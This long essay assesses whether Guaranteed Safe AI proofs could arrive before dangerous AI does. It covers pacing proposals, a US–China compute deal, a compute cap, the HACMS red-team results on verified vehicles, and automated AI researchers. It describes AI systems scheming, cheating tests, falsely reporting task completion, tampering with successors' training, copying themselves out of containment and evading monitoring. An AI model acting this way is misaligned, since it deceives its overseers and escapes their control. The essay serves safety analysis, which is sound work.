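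In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that one or two extra years before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

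The November sequel proposes legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next generation, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

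These waits would add up over several generations of models. Häggström (2026), who wants AI companies to stop altogether, assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations remain once AI begins to improve itself, which he calls an optimistic assumption. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The true delay would probably be shorter, since companies could use each wait to prepare the next training run in other ways.

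Even an 18-month postponement would be too short if the guarantee were two years late. But Amodei's proposed wait exempts safety work, so verification researchers could use each new model for two or three months before capabilities researchers could. That might make M earlier as well as T later.

Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under one version, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a developer whose model reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. That evidence could include a proof certificate, although developers could presumably offer weaker evidence too. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) similarly asks AI companies for a jointly negotiated pacing framework that outsiders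 can verify, and for cooperation until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He thinks a broad international slowdown or pause is unlikely in the near future because compliance is hard to verify and countries might cheat, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*. Anthropic had sounded more open to the idea in June, when it called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

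Political reactions have also been discouraging. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and he concludes that a slowdown will not happen. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States has enough of a lead over China to manage the risk from a unilateral slowdown. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. The request is fair because two of Amodei's three reasons would apply even to a pause that nobody could evade.

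### A deal that holds AI at expert level

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would postpone superintelligence by about a decade. As Alexander describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips. They would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The two governments would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when they would pause at about the level of the best human experts.

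This amounts to stopping inside or near Ammann's band. During the pause, safety would rest mainly on containment: guarded data centres, monitoring by other AI systems, and too little bandwidth for an AI system to copy itself out. Alexander says none of this would hold a superintelligence. Meanwhile, billions of expert-level AIs would work on alignment. In the best outcome he describes, a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers could prove things about would replace today's AI, so the pause might produce a GS AI-type guarantee.

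The 2040 date is flexible. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, and Alexander would accept a wait until 2100 once aligned AI systems controlled nuclear weapons and could keep the peace.

Until then, waiting has its own dangers. Arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might be able to produce an intelligence explosion in a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let people train dangerous AI on university computers, where no inspector would find it. Alexander concludes that the signatories should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

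If the agreement collapsed, there could also be less time left than if it had never been made. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that by then the world might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, so a renewed race would go faster. To address this, Plan A calls for destroying the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down.

The plan's creators put the chance that governments will adopt it, or something like it, at 5–20%. Suppose a deal begins in 2029 and has a 5% chance of collapsing each year (a made-up figure). It would have about a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of surviving until 2038. The chance that a deal exists and lasts long enough for a GS AI guarantee due in 2038 is then 3–13%. Kokotajlo also sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even under Plan A. Overall, he expects that people will not solve the alignment problem in time.

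### A compute cap that waits for proof

All the proposals so far give safety researchers more time, but not necessarily enough. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre suggests a rule that could postpone the deadline until safety can be guaranteed.

In his example, developers may use at most 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. The US government first asks companies to stop any larger training runs. Within about a year, companies must register runs above 10²⁵ operations, and the most powerful clusters of chips need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency later takes over. It can raise the cap if that is safe "at say the level of provable safety guarantees", or lower it if better algorithms make the same amount of computing more dangerous.

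If the agency insisted on that level and the cap held, T could not come before M, so the gap would never be negative. The pessimistic argument's premise that dangerous systems set a deadline for the work would then be false. Finishing the research a year sooner would still be valuable, but because it would bring the benefits of advanced AI forward by a year rather than because it would improve the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

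The agency would need to decide what counts as a sufficient guarantee. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. A proof certificate gives part of that reason, but inspectors would still have to judge whether the world model was accurate, and they might face strong commercial pressure to accept a weak model. Bostrom similarly says that rules permitting AGI only once it meets safety standards may be better than a ban in theory, but that sensible criteria could be hard to write precisely.

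GS AI could help enforce a cap on training before its guarantees are strong enough to justify lifting the cap. Ammann suggests using its methods to prove that a cluster of chips has stayed within an agreed training limit, without revealing anything else about the work. This is a much smaller task than modelling the world, so it could help postpone the deadline and give researchers more time to develop the more ambitious guarantees.

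### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths, so people it could have saved would die during a delay, even if the delay made it safer. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer under a cap, but replies that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits after a wait, while a rushed launch might lose them for good. The 62 million people who die in each year of waiting would not receive those benefits.

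Bostrom's simplest calculation considers only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If the alternative is never to build it, launching with a probability *p* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But it is more useful to ask how long a guarantee would be worth waiting for, since few people propose never building superintelligence and GS AI researchers don't need a permanent ban.

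Bostrom's assumptions give an answer. Suppose that a guarantee will reduce the risk from *p* to 1%, and that nothing else will make AI safer in the meantime. Waiting *w* years for it increases life expectancy if:

40 × (1 − e^(−*w*/40)) + 1,400 × 0.99 × e^(−*w*/40) > 1,400 × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the long life they can expect afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving until then. The right-hand side is life expectancy with an immediate launch.

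| Risk of an immediate launch | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 years |
| 20% | 8.8 years |
| 50% | 28.5 years |

A wait of several years for GS AI can be justified if the risk is 20% or more, even without counting future generations. Bostrom deliberately leaves out everyone who might live in the future, and including them would probably make the justified waits much longer. The waits would be shorter if other safety methods reduced the risk of launching early. GS AI also justifies a shorter wait than it would if it were certain to work.

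When safety improves steadily instead, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date is:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the initial risk and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it removes half each year, the best wait is about four years. If it removes only 1%, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. A GS AI programme might remove little risk for years and then most of it at once, so a decision-maker who judged it by yearly results could abandon it too soon.

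Pauses may also backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. For example, work could move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban could become permanent. A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to accept another when they need it. He is more favourable to a leading company pausing while it is still ahead, since this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months, which could be enough to complete a nearly finished proof but not to build a world model from scratch.

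## What partial or late guarantees are worth

Some guarantees are useful even if they are partial or late, so the four-premise argument is too strict when it excludes any guarantee not finished before the deadline. Engineers have protected real vehicles by verifying only part of their software, and a guarantee for a power grid could come a year late and still provide most of its benefit. Partial or late guarantees are less useful for the most capable AI systems.

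### Small guarantees that work alone

Dalrymple and colleagues expect some quick partial successes, such as provably compliant cybersecurity, geofencing (keeping a vehicle or device inside a fixed area), remote kill switches, and verified sensors and actuators. They think these may be feasible even if the most ambitious GS AI proposals are not.

A guarantee still needs a world model, a specification and a verifier, and a verified geofence has all three. The model covers the vehicle's motion and the accuracy of its position estimates, and the specification is a boundary on a map. This guarantee is complete, though its claim is modest. Finishing half of a proof that an AI system will never cause a catastrophe, by contrast, does not guarantee a proportional reduction in catastrophes.

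The paper's worked examples differ greatly in how much of the world must be modeled. Translating a program from one language to another and proving that both versions behave alike requires a description of little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, whereas an AI system that designs geoengineering schemes would need a model of the climate. The translator would be useful even if nobody ever built the climate model.

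The "anytime" portfolio that Dalrymple and colleagues want would combine research on weak methods that need few resources with research on strong methods that need many. They also want several layers of protection at once. If two safeguards each fail one time in 100, and fail independently, both fail only one time in 10,000. A clever attacker could look for a weakness they share, so the real failure rate would probably be higher, but a small verified component can add protection without having to provide all of it.

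### What attackers could do to verified vehicles

The best evidence on partial guarantees comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in the 2010s. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles with mathematical proofs, and a "red team" of professional hackers tried to break in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the attackers had the complete source code and design documents but no physical access to the vehicles. The defenders' proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

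The original vehicles were easy to hack. The red team connected to a quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers were confident that their Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots, was immune to such attacks, but according to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team quickly broke into it and reached the flight-control computer.

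The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, which rules out many common break-ins, and that it would discard any message without valid credentials. In the next phase they added an unverified camera program, because real vehicles nearly always contain some old software. A verified operating-system core called seL4 kept the camera program in its own partition, away from the flight controls.

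| Vehicle | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Source code and six weeks | Took control in flight |
| Quadcopter after the first phase | Source code and six weeks | Could not break in |
| Quadcopter and helicopter after the second phase | The same, plus administrator access to the camera's partition | Could not leave the partition or disrupt the vehicle |

In one test, the red team attacked from inside the quadcopter's camera partition during flight. They destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying. DARPA later repeated the experiment on the helicopter with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how it handled.

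At least for software, HACMS therefore contradicts the premise that an unfinished guarantee protects little. The quadcopter resisted attack after 16 months, when it still lacked some of its original navigation features and much of the programme remained. Fisher and colleagues advise other projects not to verify all their code, and compare the method to giving an old building new foundations to protect it from earthquakes. But the foundations have to be fully verified. If the proof of isolation had covered only half of seL4, the red team could have looked for a way through the other half.

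DARPA says that nobody has successfully hacked the system to this day, and that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed. The red team's final report is more guarded. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits the defenders with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but it also lists problems that remained:

- An aircraft violated its geofence because the specification did not match what the designers wanted.
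- The red team found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software had a poor model of how well it could slow down.
- Communications were still vulnerable, partly because the programme had left much of that subject out.
- Non-experts could misuse the tools and believe they had stronger guarantees than they did.

Both accounts can be true if DARPA means that nobody has broken through the verified isolation. The red team's list is more useful for GS AI. The geofence failed because of its specification, and the ground vehicle failed because of its world model. GS AI would have to extend both components from vehicles to much of human life.

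A test in 2026 had a similar result. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in the programming language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer removed the proofs to hide that the code was verified, then told Anthropic's Claude to attack it. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the program through an unverified file parser, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

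### Why some late guarantees keep their value

A guarantee that misses the deadline can still protect systems that people build or use afterwards. One reason is that developers may have to pay much of the cost only once. They have to repeat thorough safety evaluations for each new AI system, and are tempted to cut corners because of the expense. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist, checking another system will be much cheaper. For example, if a power company replaces the AI system that runs its grid, it can keep most of the world model and the specification because the power lines and the permitted frequency range stay the same.

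Suppose, using invented figures, that the model and specification cost $100 million, each verification costs $2 million, and a comparable round of evaluations costs $10 million. GS AI would then be cheaper in total from the thirteenth system onwards. A guarantee that arrived too late for the first three systems could still save money on later ones, and developers would have less reason to skip it.

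HACMS gives this some support, since DARPA went on to apply the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. But the savings depend on the old model staying accurate. If the grid model assumes nobody can forge readings from more than two sensors at once, and newer AI makes it easy to forge 50, the engineers have to revise the model and prove everything again.

Late certificates could also help rivals make agreements. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that several nuclear treaties were possible largely because each country could check that the others were not diverting nuclear work to military use. Countries with powerful AI would have similar worries as long as they remained rivals. A certificate that became available five years into a long pause like the one in Plan A could still make the remaining years safer, but it would not help if the agreement had already collapsed for lack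 of trust.

Andrew Dickson, the critic who doubts that AI will help with modelling in time, argues that an inspector can check that a proof is valid but may not be able to tell whether it describes the machine being inspected, which could have a hidden back door or a manufacturing fault. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, but Ammann accepts that the inspector must also be able to trust the hardware. Tamper-resistant hardware therefore also has to be ready.

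The strongest case for the value of late guarantees is infrastructure. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search 281 open-source software projects for security flaws and found 23,019 possible flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these by 22 May and confirmed 1,726. Only 97 fixes had reached the projects by then, which Anthropic attributes to a shortage of people to check the findings.

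An AI system that finds software flaws can help attackers as much as defenders, but Ammann argues that verified software could free defenders entirely from the race to repair flaws before someone exploits them. Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually but warns that the transition may be "tumultuous". Verified replacements for important programs would be valuable during that period and after it. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes work on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

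Better security would also help with AI risk more directly. One commenter on Ammann's post argues that a company could build an AI system safe enough to rely on and still fail if a hostile state stole a copy. AI companies also need secure software to contain systems they don't trust. The post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* quotes an AI control researcher who was counting on SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, and asked the post's author to make sure it wasn't broken.

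### The same delay in two different cases

A guarantee for a power grid's AI controller might be ready a year after the controller itself. The operator could keep the old controller for that year and lose only the savings from the new one. If the operator installed the new controller at once, the grid would run without a guarantee for a year. A serious blackout might happen and people might die, but engineers could restore the power and install the guarantee when it was ready.

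If the controller stays in use for *L* years, the guarantee is *d* years late, and it prevents the same expected harm in each year of use, the share of its value that survives is:

(*L* − *d*) / *L*

For a controller that lasts 20 years, a one-year delay leaves 95% of the value.

A guarantee for the first automated AI researchers might not be ready until a year after their release. Their main job is to build better AI systems, and if a new generation appears every four months, the company will be on its fourth by then. A misaligned first generation could have tampered with the training of the second, which could have done the same to the third. The first generation might also have copied itself to computers outside the company. The company could install the guarantee's checks on its current systems, but that would not bring back an escaped copy. The fourth generation might also be capable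 of things that the world model did not allow for.

A single failure in the first year could end any chance of using a guarantee later, so the benefit can't be averaged as if it were steady from year to year. The half-life in the decay formula could therefore be months.

The company could wait, as the grid operator could, but it might lose its lead if it waited a year, and Amodei proposes much shorter waits. A late guarantee would be worth more if other safeguards had contained the researchers in the meantime, or if an agreement had stopped them from building successors.

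The grid case also depends on the favourable assumption that the grid stays much the same for 20 years. In the Plan A scenario, the economy eventually doubles in just over a year, and power companies would be constantly rebuilding their grids. If a controller and its world model lasted only three years, a one-year delay would lose a third of the guarantee's value. And if a misaligned AI system had taken control, a proof about grid frequency would be worth little.

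### Whether anyone can model the worst threats

Dickson's main objection is that the gravest threats are the hardest to model. He does not expect provably safe DNA-synthesis machines, drones strongly guaranteed never to harm anyone, or chatbots proven never to misinform. He argues that if researchers cannot give guarantees against these fairly simple threats, they are even less likely to give them against an AI system that escapes human control.

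In the DNA machine example, Dickson thinks researchers would have to simulate an entire human body at the molecular level to predict whether a virus is dangerous. Ammann replies that this confuses an exact prediction with a safe limit. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers would only need to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the wider defence system based on it is too hard to build with current technology.

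Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests a simpler approach in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences it considered safe, and the manufacturer would prove that the synthesis machine could not make anything else. The proof would need a model of the machine but not of the human body. The board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, which is the hardest question. This seems a good trade-off for DNA synthesis, where even a cautious list could be useful. The approach seems harder to apply to a general AI system, because nobody can list in advance all the safe things it might say or do.

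Dickson is probably right to doubt complete guarantees against the worst threats, at least in the near term, but a narrow guarantee can still block one route to a catastrophe. Ammann does not present GS AI as a full answer to AI risk either, and thinks it works best where the science is solid and the outcome does not depend on what particular individuals do.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the approaches to AI safety. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that its advocates claim too much. He points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann agrees, but GS AI would check an AI system's outputs against a world model and would not need to verify its internal workings. Hatfield-Dodds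 thinks this only moves the problem, since someone would then have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

He broadly favours using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace safety work on general AI. Machine learning will still beat hand-written rules at many tasks, so people will keep using it and somebody will have to deal with the remaining risks. He also doesn't think the world can stay safe by building only AI tools that answer questions, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out the answer.

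His strongest objection, in a comment on Ammann's post, is that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that GS AI is feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. He adds that the two arguments often come from different advocates. HACMS is strong evidence that verified software can resist expert attackers, but very weak evidence that anyone can model the effects of a general AI system. Verified software would be worth having even if it came late, whereas a year's delay in a guarantee for general AI could be fatal. Funders who count the benefits of secure power grids in favour of a guarantee for general AI are therefore making the same mistake, because the two are different projects.

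Hatfield-Dodds calls the larger agenda "vaporware", a product that is announced but never delivered. Another commenter replied that this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old, ARIA and others were funding projects to test the ideas, and some researchers were deliberately doing conceptual work until AI could help with the rest. That defence was reasonable in early 2025, but it weakens with each year without a convincing demonstration.

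Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) proposed one such demonstration, designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet an advocate $10,000 to $1,000 that it would not succeed. He wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a verified design and at least three working copies. If there are, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. The advocate needed about a 9% chance of success to break even, and later estimated the chance at below 10% because no relevant project combining software and physical hardware had started in the previous six months.

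## Whether automated AI researchers could finish the work in time

The advocate who bet on the unpickable lock did not concede when the chances fell below 10%, because it was still unclear how far AI help alone might take the project. The same uncertainty applies to GS AI as a whole, since AI researchers may be able to finish in time even if the forecast that human researchers won't is correct.

An *automated AI researcher* is an AI system that can do most of a human researcher's work without step-by-step direction. A company that had one could run thousands of copies, which might do decades of verification work in months. They would have to finish within the *window*, the time between their arrival and the deadline. A programme far behind schedule at the start of the window could still finish in time if AI sped up enough of the remaining work.

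### Dickson's argument that help will come too late

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that advanced AI would soon make it technically feasible to build AGI that provably meets human requirements. Andrew Dickson answered in August 2024 that AI would not help enough until it was too late. His argument has four steps:

1. AI will probably get much better at proving theorems.
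2. Many of the greatest difficulties come before the proof, when people write the world model and the specification and collect the data that the model needs.
3. AGI would not remove those difficulties, because it would only match human experts, who have worked on them for decades. If any AI can remove them, it will be superintelligence.
4. A safety method that has to wait for superintelligence comes too late to protect anyone from it.

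Nobody in this debate disputes that AI will help with proofs. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs within about two years. AI's results in mathematics since then have matched that expectation.

Dickson's evidence that modelling is harder comes largely from biology. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A Google project spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain. It produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the errors. Better theorem provers would not have sped up either project much.

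Dickson's claim that AGI would not be enough is weaker. He estimates that experts have spent millions of person-hours on the relevant problems, from basic physics to brain scanning, and doubts that several orders of magnitude more expert labour would transform them. But 100,000 automated researchers working around the clock at human speed would add 2.4 million person-hours a day. If a shortage of expert labour is holding up modelling, that would make an enormous difference. Dickson's conclusion follows only if modelling depends on things that extra labour cannot replace, such as measurements that take months or ideas that have to come one after another.

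### Modelling help before superintelligence

Ammann replies, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that AI should give useful help with modelling well before superintelligence. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write models and to search each draft for surprising consequences, since a surprise often means that something is missing. In a model of the power grid, for example, an assistant might point out that the draft lets a broken line keep carrying current.

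Ammann cites WorldCoder, an AI agent that models its surroundings by writing a program, as evidence that this ability was appearing before anyone had spent much money on it. Other AI systems could search the scientific literature for hypotheses to build models from. Neither task requires an AI that understands biology better than every biologist.

The modelling job may also be smaller than Dickson assumes, because a guarantee only has to show that a system stays within safe limits. To show that a machine stays below 50 degrees, for example, the model's builders don't need a complete measurement of the machine's starting state.

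Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers represented the rubber with three extra springs, and according to Ammann this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The success of such a crude model is encouraging, but nobody had proved a limit on its errors. A guarantee would need that limit, and proving one could take longer than adding the springs.

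Specifications can be simpler too. In one design, an advanced AI controller runs a system while a cautious, trusted controller stands by. The verifier only has to prove that, for the next couple of steps, the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than that everything the advanced controller might ever do is safe. If the advanced controller is about to take the system beyond the point where the trusted one could recover it, the trusted one takes over. This suits a power grid, which engineers already know how to run cautiously. It is harder to see what the backup would be for an AI system that does research.

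Ammann's case against waiting for superintelligence is convincing, but it leaves open how much faster modelling would become. Ammann also opposes fully automating the world model, because an AI system could make mistakes in it or tamper with it. Human experts should therefore be able to read and audit the whole model, which would limit the speed of modelling because they would have to keep up with the AI assistants.

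### Human habits and physical infrastructure

A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* thought that even with powerful AI assistance, its agenda would take at least five to ten years of something like a Manhattan Project. The essay relied on a forecast of superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029, which would leave too little time.

Steve Omohundro replied that if AI advances that quickly, AIs will do most of the work. People will have to decide what they want the AIs to accomplish, but they can do that before AI becomes dangerous, or powerful enough to build the safe infrastructure. The essay therefore recommends preparing for future tools rather than building large systems with current ones. For example, a team might spend a year making an AI controller for an industrial process, but two years later a tool could produce a verified one in an afternoon from a description of the requirements.

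The commenter accepted this but did not expect proofs to be the main bottleneck. People would also have to upgrade a lot of existing infrastructure, much of it physical, and change how they work, with programmers making verification routine.

Omohundro answered that programmers only need to realise that formal verification matters and tell AIs to do it, without learning it themselves. He also pointed to how fast Microsoft, Meta and Google were building data centres, which suggests that physical construction can be quick when companies care enough.

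Automated AI researchers would probably speed up programming more than the replacement of infrastructure. An AI system might rewrite a grid's control software overnight, but engineers would still have to visit the substations and replace equipment that the new proofs did not cover. Technology companies built data centres quickly because they expected to profit from them, but a water company has no similar reason to replace pumps that still work.

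Omohundro also suspects that the big changes won't begin until AI has caused disasters. If so, much of the time between the arrival of automated researchers and the deadline could be lost. For example, if the researchers arrive a year before the deadline and the disaster that persuades people to act comes seven months later, they have five months to finish the work, including any construction.

### When a late start is early enough

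These disagreements are easier to compare after dividing the remaining work into two kinds. *Slow work* is work that AI speeds up little, such as physical measurement or agreement on specifications. *Fast work* is work that AI speeds up greatly, such as writing proofs. Automated researchers who start when the window opens will finish in time if:

slow work ÷ its speed-up + fast work ÷ its speed-up ≤ window

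Suppose, with made-up numbers, that human researchers working at their usual pace would need 2 years to finish the slow work and 8 years to finish the fast work. If AI makes the slow work 2 times faster and the fast work 30 times faster, the slow work takes a year and the fast work takes a little over three months, for a total of about 15 months. If the window is six months, the guarantee comes about nine months late.

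The table shows how some changes would affect the result:

| Change | Slow work takes | Fast work takes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3.2 months | 15.2 months |
| All the fast work is done beforehand | 12 months | 0 | 12 months |
| AI writes proofs 300 times faster | 12 months | 0.3 months | 12.3 months |
| Only 0.4 years of slow work remain | 2.4 months | 3.2 months | 5.6 months |
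| AI makes the slow work 10 times faster | 2.4 months | 3.2 months | 5.6 months |

Only the last two changes meet the six-month deadline. If human researchers spent eight years writing every proof in advance, they would save just three months, because automated researchers could write the proofs in that time. The slow work would still take a year, twice the time available. But if human researchers did most of the slow work early and left only 0.4 years of it, the automated researchers could finish it and write all the proofs with about two weeks to spare.

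The last row is roughly what Ammann hopes for. With two years of slow work left, modelling assistants and other tools would have to make that work about 8.6 times faster for the whole job to fit into six months. If Dickson is right that AGI would barely speed up the slow work, the total is about 27 months. Ammann's reply shows that Dickson could be wrong, but without an estimate of the speed-up, it doesn't show that the work would be done in time.

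The formula assumes that the proofs can't start until the model and the specification are finished. Researchers could start some proofs from a draft, but the slow work would still take 12 months even if the two kinds of work overlapped completely.

If the window were only 90 days, the upper end of the wait that Amodei proposes, even the fast work would not fit, because eight years of proofs at 30 times human speed take 97 days. Before the window opened, people would have to finish all the slow work and about seven months' worth of the proofs. The speed of proof writing therefore matters a great deal when the window is very short, and measurements of current AI systems give a better idea of that speed than the invented factor of 30.

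### Research that has to happen in order

Some work is slow even though it involves no measurements or construction. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, illustrates this with an imaginary alignment project that needs 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of those can be split into five-year pieces that many people can work on in parallel. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available.

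If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, since researchers can work on the four long pieces at the same time. If it comes two years sooner, the project fails, even if they have completed all 900 person-years of the other work. Soares was criticizing alignment researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by pointing to the safety progress it brings. He thinks they often gain research that could have been done in parallel but lose calendar time that nobody can replace.

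Soares expects work that depends on finding the right concepts to require steps done one after another. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation of researchers in a flawed framework before someone understands it well enough to replace it. He sees this pattern in the history of quantum physics and some areas of mathematics. Observing how existing AI systems behave is much easier to divide among a large team.

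Person-years can therefore be a misleading measure of whether the work could finish in time. Slow work that takes two years takes two calendar years even with as many researchers as the job can use. If each idea depended on the last, 100,000 automated researchers working 2.4 million person-hours a day would barely shorten one of Soares's long pieces of work.

However, automated researchers might think faster as well as being more numerous. To get through a 25-year sequence of ideas in six months, they would need to work 50 times as fast as people. That might be possible if the sequence consists only of thought, but not if some steps are experiments that take a year.

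Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how limits on parallel work would affect technological growth after AI automates research. Mild limits would slow the explosion in growth, and severe ones would prevent it. But AI could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers. For example, AI systems could improve their judgement about what to investigate much faster than people do. They also presumably wouldn't leave to start rival companies, as human researchers often do.

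The same limits could therefore hold back the researchers building more powerful AI, which would lengthen the window and partly make up for slow progress on the guarantee. Soares's argument is most worrying if safety research needs long sequences of ideas and capabilities research doesn't. One commenter on his post guessed that Soares believes this about capabilities research, and compared the belief to the view that developers can reach AGI with roughly current methods and no fundamentally new insights.

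Another commenter pointed out that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering work is much easier to divide, as the rapid technological progress of wartime shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once a framework exists, a huge number of engineers could probably work on it in parallel.

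By this standard, GS AI is further along than alignment in general. It has a framework of three components, and for a system like a power grid, the remaining work is mostly engineering. For an AI system that acts throughout the economy, there are still conceptual problems to solve, such as how to define harm and how to combine known probabilities with complete ignorance in one enormous model. These problems are the most likely to be Soares's long pieces, although nobody has shown that they would take 25 years.

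### Why proofs suit workers that nobody trusts

Automated researchers could also finish in time but produce work that nobody should rely on. They might make mistakes, or they might be *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing a goal of their own. Proofs have an unusual advantage here because they can be checked without trusting the researcher that wrote them.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work by examining the work itself and judging it by examining the process that produced it. People normally do both. A scientist reading a colleague's paper looks at the argument but also knows that the colleague was probably trying to get it right. This is harder to know about an AI system, so more of the evidence has to come from the work itself.

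A proof certificate can provide all of it. A scheming AI system could refuse to write the proof, or waste months pretending to try, but a sound checker would reject a false proof. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about getting safe research out of possible schemers when experiments or formal methods can check it than when the research is conceptual. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, and experts often go on disagreeing. He still finds using schemers frightening and would want it to be temporary.

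*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), draws a similar line between "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. It also gives examples of why checking matters. When researchers set Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. An AI system that behaved like this while writing proofs would waste some computing time, but the checker would reject the result.

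The checker also makes it safe to use many unreliable workers. If AI systems submit 500 flawed proofs and one good one, the checker accepts only the good one. But if they submit 500 flawed world models to a human reviewer who misses one flawed model in 100, about five get through, and adding more automated researchers increases that number.

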